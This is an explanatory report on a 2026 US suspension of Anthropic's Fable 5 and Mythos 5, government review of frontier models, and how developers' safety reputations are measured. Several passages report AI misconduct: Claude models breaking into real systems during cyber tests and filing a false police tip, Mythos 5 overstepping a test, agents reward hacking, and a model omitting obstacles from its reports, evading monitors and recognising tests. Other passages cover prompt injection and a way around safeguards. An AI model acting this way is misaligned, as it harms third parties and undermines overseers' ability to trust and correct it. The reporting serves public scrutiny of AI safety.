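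The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details and the government had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking only foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so blocking by location would miss an Indian engineer in Seattle and wrongly block an American on holiday in Rome. A business customer may also have thousands of staff using one account, or may build Claude into a product for people Anthropic never deals with. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

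The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. The department based the letter on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

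Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two weak points in the legal argument. First, the department had said in three advisory opinions, still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill now before Congress would give it power over remote access. Second, the military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered the whole world. In the department's favour, the advisory opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, whereas a foreign intelligence service could get most of the benefit of a powerful hacking model by typing questions into it, without obtaining the model.

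### Amazon's report

According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN learned that Amazon was the partner that told the government about the problem. Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, its investor, supplier, reseller and competitor, had written the report.

Amazon had reasons both to report the problem and to keep quiet about it. The shutdown cost it sales of Fable 5 on its own cloud and put its stake in Anthropic at risk, so sabotaging Anthropic would have been expensive. But Amazon also gained during those weeks, because its Bedrock platform was one of the ways approved customers could get GPT-5.6. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn. Security researchers often report flaws without knowing how officials will respond, and Amazon later helped Anthropic review the finding.

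### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that these were roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, so the government approved selected users of the riskier product while the safer one stayed off the market.

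Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests in ordinary coding more often than before, and the model then passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made four promises in the same document. It will give the government expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release, with its own staff helping the testers. It will quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing capacity for testing. It will also work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Computing capacity is hard to spare for a company as short of chips as Anthropic was, and the other three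 promises may slow its releases or give officials an early view of its plans.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or if circumstances changed. Changed circumstances could mean almost anything, so Anthropic could meet every requirement and still lose permission to sell abroad.

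### Limits on GPT-5.6

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance, according to the article. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 partners on 26 June. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

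Altman objected to government control over model releases as a lasting arrangement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such control keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the security teams that need them. OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought doing so was the fastest way to a general release, which followed on 9 July.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no published order compelled it. But it made the decision while a government order was keeping a competitor's newest models off the market. According to The Decoder, Lutnick also called Altman after OpenAI had told senior officials its plans. A developer in that position could refuse, but would have to guess the consequences.

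### What each developer has agreed to

In late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to government testing, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Officials had pressed the company by email, and a Meta spokesman said it expected to sign an agreement soon. Meta had released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April, and it may not want outsiders to see new designs early when it is investing so heavily.

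| Developer | Early access for government testers | Government limits on a release in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement with CAISI, renegotiated in May | GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 partners, 26 June to 9 July | Tom's Hardware; Quartz |
| Anthropic | Agreement with CAISI, renegotiated in May; wider promises in June | Fable 5 off for 18 days; Commerce can reimpose controls | Tom's Hardware; Sobhan |
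| Google DeepMind | Agreement with CAISI since May | None known | Tom's Hardware |
| xAI | Agreement with CAISI since May | None known | Tom's Hardware |
| Meta | Expected in June to sign an agreement | None known | The Next Web |

The White House finished its own review framework in August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. These included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google had shown officials a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July.

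The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the White House did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The article cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework defines neither term clearly. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's staff may have limited access to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

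All five developers and Nvidia then signed a separate White House accord on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duties. Its commitments concern oversight inside the companies, so Meta's signature doesn't show that it shares models before release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing, according to Stan's (2026) *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

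At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### What the shutdown cost and who gained

Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before it was shut down, so few can have built much on it. Most could return to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. A shutdown six months after launch would have been far worse, because by then a software company might have rewritten its instructions for the model, tested them on thousands of cases and promised its own customers a level of quality that Opus 4.8 couldn't match.

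Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the court may have little left to decide.

Anthropic's direct loss was probably modest. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. A month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic. If its share of all Anthropic's sales had been the same from launch, 18 days without it would have cost the company about $260 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The actual loss was probably lower, because many customers presumably bought other Claude models instead.

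Limits on its own new model made it harder for OpenAI, the obvious rival, to benefit from the restrictions on Anthropic. From 12 June to 1 July, businesses could not simply buy either company's newest model, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on at least one major coding test. Fable 5 then had eight days on general sale before GPT-5.6 arrived. OpenAI gained ground over the summer, but for customers who said they switched to save money, its price cuts are a better explanation than the restrictions.

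The effect on trust is harder to measure. The contingency plans that firms had made for the spring's outages were useful even though Anthropic's chips and software worked throughout. A firm that had two suppliers and had already tested its instructions on both could have moved its work that weekend.

### How approval favours well-connected firms

Companies gain a commercial advantage when officials choose them as the first customers. The 20 or so partners in OpenAI's preview could use GPT-5.6 for 13 days before their competitors could. A security company among them could have used the model to find and fix flaws for clients, and advertised that work, while an equally competent company outside the preview could not. OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names, so outsiders cannot check whether they were chosen for their skill, their importance to national infrastructure or their contacts.

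Developers compete for the government's goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the White House framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A large developer can keep staff in Washington who know what officials want. A start-up that officials did not invite in August could not read the rules it was supposed to follow voluntarily, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out on the morning of the meeting.

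The wait also affects competition. If a developer's lead lasts about three months, a 30-day review that starts when the model is ready uses up a third of it. A developer that can run its own final checks during the review loses much less. The reported limits on staff access make those checks harder to run, and would also stop a developer from using the new model to write code for the next one.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, so companies that make them face no review and can release when they like, which helps those trying to catch up. Some smaller developers fear the exemption could hurt them, because cautious buyers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Both effects could happen at once if start-ups choose open models and banks avoid them. Officials told companies in August that they were considering including open models, according to Mitchell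 (2026) in *SCOOP*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order bans mandatory licensing, but a voluntary process can work like a licence if developers that stay out risk a directive. OpenAI asked the government to put the Commerce Department's AI specialists at the centre of testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has co-sponsored a bill that would give oversight to a civilian agency.

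### Buyers outside the United States

The directive targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. If the company had been able to verify users' nationality, a car-parts maker in Stuttgart would have lost access while its competitor in Ohio kept it.

Keeping its data in Europe, as many European customers ask American cloud companies to do, would not have helped the German firm, because the order applied to people wherever they were. A contract that guaranteed service would not have helped either, since Anthropic had to obey the order. A second American supplier offered limited protection, because in the last days of June GPT-5.6 was available only to customers the US government had approved.

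The partial return showed the same preference. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to some US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure, and on 30 June was still asking the government to widen access to its international partners. A French engineer at an approved American company could use the model while a French power company had to wait. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was still unclear whether any foreign governments would be among the "trusted partners" that get covered models early.

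Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI supply. Such statements have been much more common than cancelled contracts. France's armed forces chose Mistral in January, five months before the directive, and South Korea had also begun funding national models before it, so neither decision was a response to it. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter after the shutdown. That figure combines domestic and foreign customers, and large buyers with contracts may take a year or more to switch, but it makes a mass departure unlikely.

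Open-weight models offer the most complete protection against being cut off. A buyer who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its maker or any government decides, and the White House framework reportedly says it does not restrict open models after release. But the buyer has to pay for chips and engineers, usually accepts a weaker model, and may still depend on the maker for the next version. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a European ministry would be exchanging one political risk for another. Chinese open models accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's usage this year, but they are also very cheap, so it is unclear from usage alone how many customers chose them for independence.

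The directive created a new task for foreign firms that stay with American models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. A multinational that records its users' nationality could ask a developer to keep its American staff connected during another suspension, but it would have to explain to its other employees why they had lost access.

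### Security policy or political pressure

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, so people suspected that the directive was another punishment. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's tests provide the strongest evidence for this suspicion. It found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If these claims are right, the report alone gave little reason to withdraw Fable 5 and leave the others on sale. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but CAISI could contradict the company's account of what its researchers found. There had been earlier signs of hostility. CAISI's previous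 director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic.

The government's best answer is that Fable 5's safeguards restricted a more capable model than those of its competitors. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small gap in its safeguards could have led to a larger one, exposing more dangerous capabilities than a gap in a weaker model's safeguards would. On a Friday evening, three days after launch, officials could not know how far the problem went. By this argument, it did not matter that other models could do the same task. The argument justifies a short pause for checking better than it justifies an order with no stated reason or end date.

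The treatment of OpenAI also counts against a purely political explanation. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February but still had to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the directive. Commerce also let Anthropic sell again after 18 days, which is a short punishment if the aim was to damage the company. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order when customers were already using its product. The timing explains part of that difference, since officials learned of Amazon's report only once Fable 5 was on sale. Poor relations may explain some of the rest, because officials who trusted Anthropic could have called and asked for a pause.

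The evidence is therefore consistent with officials having a real security concern but responding more harshly than necessary. It is not enough to determine how much of the harshness was political. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

Anthropic's position made it harder for the company to complain. It had warned for years about dangerous models, and even while protesting, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. These efforts did not keep the model on sale, and Anthropic's description of what Mythos 5 could do gave officials another reason to act quickly.

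## How a safety reputation is built and lost

A business can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but it can't easily find out whether the developer checked that the model won't help a hacker or ignore its instructions in some rare situation. Months of use may not reveal this either, because a serious failure might happen once in a million tasks or hurt someone who isn't a customer.

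### Why care is hard to sell

The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as the example. The seller knows whether a car is good and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case only bad cars remain.

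AI developers can spend less on safety, which is easier than leaving the market. Suppose buyers would pay 10 for a model from a careful developer and 8 for one from a careless developer, and thorough testing costs 0.8. If half the developers are careful but buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay 9 for any model. Careful developers keep 8.2 after paying for tests, while careless ones keep 9. Careful developers therefore have a reason to stop testing, and once they all do, the price falls to 8. Nobody then supplies the testing, even though buyers would pay 2 more for it and it costs only 0.8.

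Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models how people can show a quality that others can't observe. In the model, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find education easier, so only they think a degree is worth the effort. Employers can therefore rely on a degree even if it teaches nothing useful. A costly signal of safety is likewise an action that a careless company would find too expensive to copy.

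An outside audit could be such a signal. Suppose it costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 4, because the careless one must repair everything the auditors find. A reputation for safety is worth 2, the difference between the two prices. The careful developer gains 1 by buying the audit and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one buys it. After paying for both tests and audit, the careful developer keeps 8.2, slightly more than the 8 that a careless rival gets. Writing its own safety policy would cost either developer only 0.1, so both would publish one and the buyer would learn nothing from it.

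The audit distinguishes the two developers only if the reputation is worth between 1 and 4. Neither would pay for the audit if the reputation were worth 0.5, and both would if it were worth 5, although a careless company that repaired everything the auditors found would become more careful. The example also assumes that buyers value safety, though much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who never bought it.

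| Signal | What it costs a careless developer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Almost nothing | The text, and any later changes to it |
| Report on a new model | Little, unless it includes bad results | Little, because the developer runs the tests |
| Tests by outsiders | A bad score | A lot, if the testers publish their method |
| Embedded evaluators | Exposure of internal records | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
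| Incident disclosure | Bad publicity, possible lawsuits | The incidents reported, but not those left out |
| Delayed release | Lost sales | The delay, but often not the reason |
| Refused contract | Lost revenue, possible retaliation | The refusal, if the customer confirms it |

### What the signals have been worth

All five American developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards required before a company trains or releases a model. One of them, xAI, got a failing grade in July in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and its framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a danger threshold. Having a framework therefore distinguishes these companies no better than the self-written policy in the example.

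Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that voluntary commitments had begun to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Written pledges still have some use, since outsiders noticed the retreat only because the old text existed.

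Reports on new models are more informative when they contain bad news. OpenAI disclosed that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A company that only wanted to look good would have omitted both findings. But candid reports don't prove that the company acts on what they reveal. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October, saying that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His resignation is a fairly strong signal, because he gave up a good job and knew far more than any outsider.

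Anthropic went further in October and gave researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic also kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR publishes. In November it removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could at least disclose the removals. A careless company would still find such access hard to tolerate, so outsiders can learn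 more from a company's willingness to grant it than from any framework.

Amodei himself emphasises delays and refusals as signals of safety. In a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed steps from the past year that he said had lost Anthropic business. The company had models of the Mythos class in February but did not release one generally until June. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that competitors advertise their own looser ones to biologists. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and in February it refused the Pentagon's terms.

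Calvin's own list included Anthropic's weaker pause pledge, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei defended the new pledge as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. Thezvi agreed that Amodei's examples were costly but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several of them.

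In Spence's model, even an expensive signal works only if it costs a careless company more than a careful one. Turning away Chinese customers would lose any company the same sales. It can still be evidence of a company's values, because the refusal is a smaller loss to managers who want the result for its own sake. It is no evidence of competence, since a company can refuse a contract on principle and still test its models badly. Audits and outside tests are better evidence of competence.

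### How outsiders score developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and safety-test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

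The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's survey, which xAI did not do this time, and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Endorsing the statement shows agreement with a policy more than safe conduct. Both items count toward the grade for information sharing, which was Anthropic's best. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.3, so the companies' order doesn't depend on these two items.

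METR examines one company's claims in depth rather than ranking companies. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as "low" in high-stakes settings, up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of that rating. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review but did neither.

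The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The published report therefore gave outsiders too favourable a picture, which is a good reason to let reviewers see internal material.

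METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other points. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much deeper access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have no equally detailed reviews of xAI to compare with these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants in its spring pilot on the risks of AI agents inside developers.

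The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan argues that the target should be close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

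Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own open models were among the worst performers, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to leniency. The top score is open to more serious doubt, because OpenAI reported that Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. If a model behaves better under test, its score will overstate how well it normally behaves, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily measure the difference.

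The amount of cheating testers find also depends on how they detect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. In its July study, AISI had another AI model check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

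### Whether the scores agree

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

If each developer is judged by its best model here, the two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. But a match with the index at least this close would occur by chance one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible rankings of four developers are that close.

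Google did better on resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rates in the test, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In a July comparison of safeguards against dangerous misuse, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

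Grok does badly in the index, the cheating test and the safeguards comparison, but the order at the top depends on what the testers measure. Anthropic's reputation as the most careful developer fits the index, which covers policies, governance and openness. It fits the cheating test less well, because four OpenAI models did better than any of Anthropic's. Google's two results show that models from one company can differ more than the companies do. A buyer who chose Gemini because of Neon's score and then used the cheaper Flash would get an agent that cheated almost eight times as often.

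Buyers should also be careful with small gaps between scores. Anthropic warned in November that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). An eval is a test of a model's behaviour, and its results can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Anthropic has an interest in how people read such scores, but anyone can check the effect of answer order by rerunning the same questions with the answers rearranged.

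### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems in three cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth case in September, from January tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

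AISI reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose, as it normally did then, so a configuration mistake can't explain this case. Anthropic had been too quick to give that explanation in a letter to Congress, where it said incidents of this kind were best understood as the result of misconfiguration. It later retreated from the claim, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

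The Philadelphia incident was the least technical and probably the easiest for the public to understand. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July Claude filled it in, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

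The tip went into a spam folder, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the week of 5 October, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. It also informed the White House and every agency affected by the incidents it had found. On 9 October it published its findings, which included Claude exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around a paywall. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. ABC News covered the story nationally in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

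### Grok's images and the lawsuits against OpenAI

xAI's worst safety failure involved a product that anyone could use. From late December 2025, users of Grok on the social network X generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors. In January 2026 Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI an F for current harms, citing the images. Panel members also criticised "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Unlike Anthropic's test incidents, the images harmed identifiable people at scale, and the victims and the press exposed the problem.

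OpenAI's reputation has suffered most from cases involving vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards over time. OpenAI denies responsibility and introduced parental controls a month after the lawsuit. More families have since sued. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Google faces similar claims through its ties to Character.AI, a chatbot company. A jury reached a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety.

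Standard safety tests can miss this kind of harm. Anthropic pointed out in November that a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on a test that counts refusals, even though it fails people who need support. The institute's panel also noted that users can be seriously harmed even when a model scores well on tests.

OpenAI also had a hacking incident in July 2026, when one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In October, the week Robinson resigned, it fired three safety researchers, which thezvi thought it felt forced to do. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but the dismissals make it harder for OpenAI to convince researchers that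 it welcomes criticism.

### The disclosure problem

A company that searches hard for its models' faults and publishes them can seem less safe than one that doesn't search. Imagine two developers whose models each misbehave 100 times in a year. One searches thoroughly, finds 80 cases and publishes them all. The other hardly searches and publishes nothing, but journalists discover two cases. Anyone who judges by the number of publicly known cases will think the first developer's models are 40 times as dangerous, although both developers' models misbehaved equally often.

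Economists have an argument for why this should not last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that sellers should reveal the truth if buyers can verify it. The seller with the best record publishes it, buyers assume that the silent sellers are worse than average, and the next best seller then has a reason to publish too, until only the worst stay silent. The argument fails when buyers don't know whether a silent seller has any information. For example, a developer that has never searched its transcripts can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

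Anthropic's August risk report shows how disclosure can both help and harm a developer's reputation. In it, the company raised two of its own risk ratings and admitted it had missed a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the contents alarming but considered the report a moderately positive sign, because Anthropic had not been obliged to reveal them. A buyer who read only the news coverage, however, might remember just the gap.

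Being open about a fault does not excuse everything, and the Philadelphia police complained about how long Anthropic took. A company can also gain by disclosing a fault before someone else does. By 30 July Anthropic may have known what AISI was about to publish, in which case disclosing first did it less harm than it seems.

Some remedies reduce the penalty for honesty. A developer can publish how much it searched as well as what it found, as Anthropic did when it reported searching 481 million transcripts, though readers can compare companies only if competitors do the same. Outsiders can run identical tests on every model, as Gray Swan does, so that results don't depend on what developers choose to disclose. Laws can also make reporting mandatory. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a company can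 report only the incidents it knows about, so it still has some incentive not to look. Outside reviewers with access to internal records can weaken that incentive, because the company has to go through the records too. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

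## What a safety reputation earns

Anthropic has staked more on a reputation for safety than any other developer, yet it describes the commercial benefit cautiously. It told investors in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses and that it could lose customers if it lost this image. Because this is a warning about possible loss, it is better evidence that Anthropic values its image than that the image has brought in sales.

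### The weekend of 28 February

Consumers have reacted more visibly than any other group. On Friday 27 February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, according to estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Claude also reached first place in Apple's US App Store, where it had ranked 124th a month earlier.

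These percentages compare one day with the day before, which can exaggerate a change. Lee gives 9% as the average daily change in ChatGPT's uninstalls over the previous month. That must be an average of rises and falls, because uninstalls that rose by 9% every day would multiply thirteenfold in a month. Comparing several days with the month before is safer. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days.

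The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if just 1% of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

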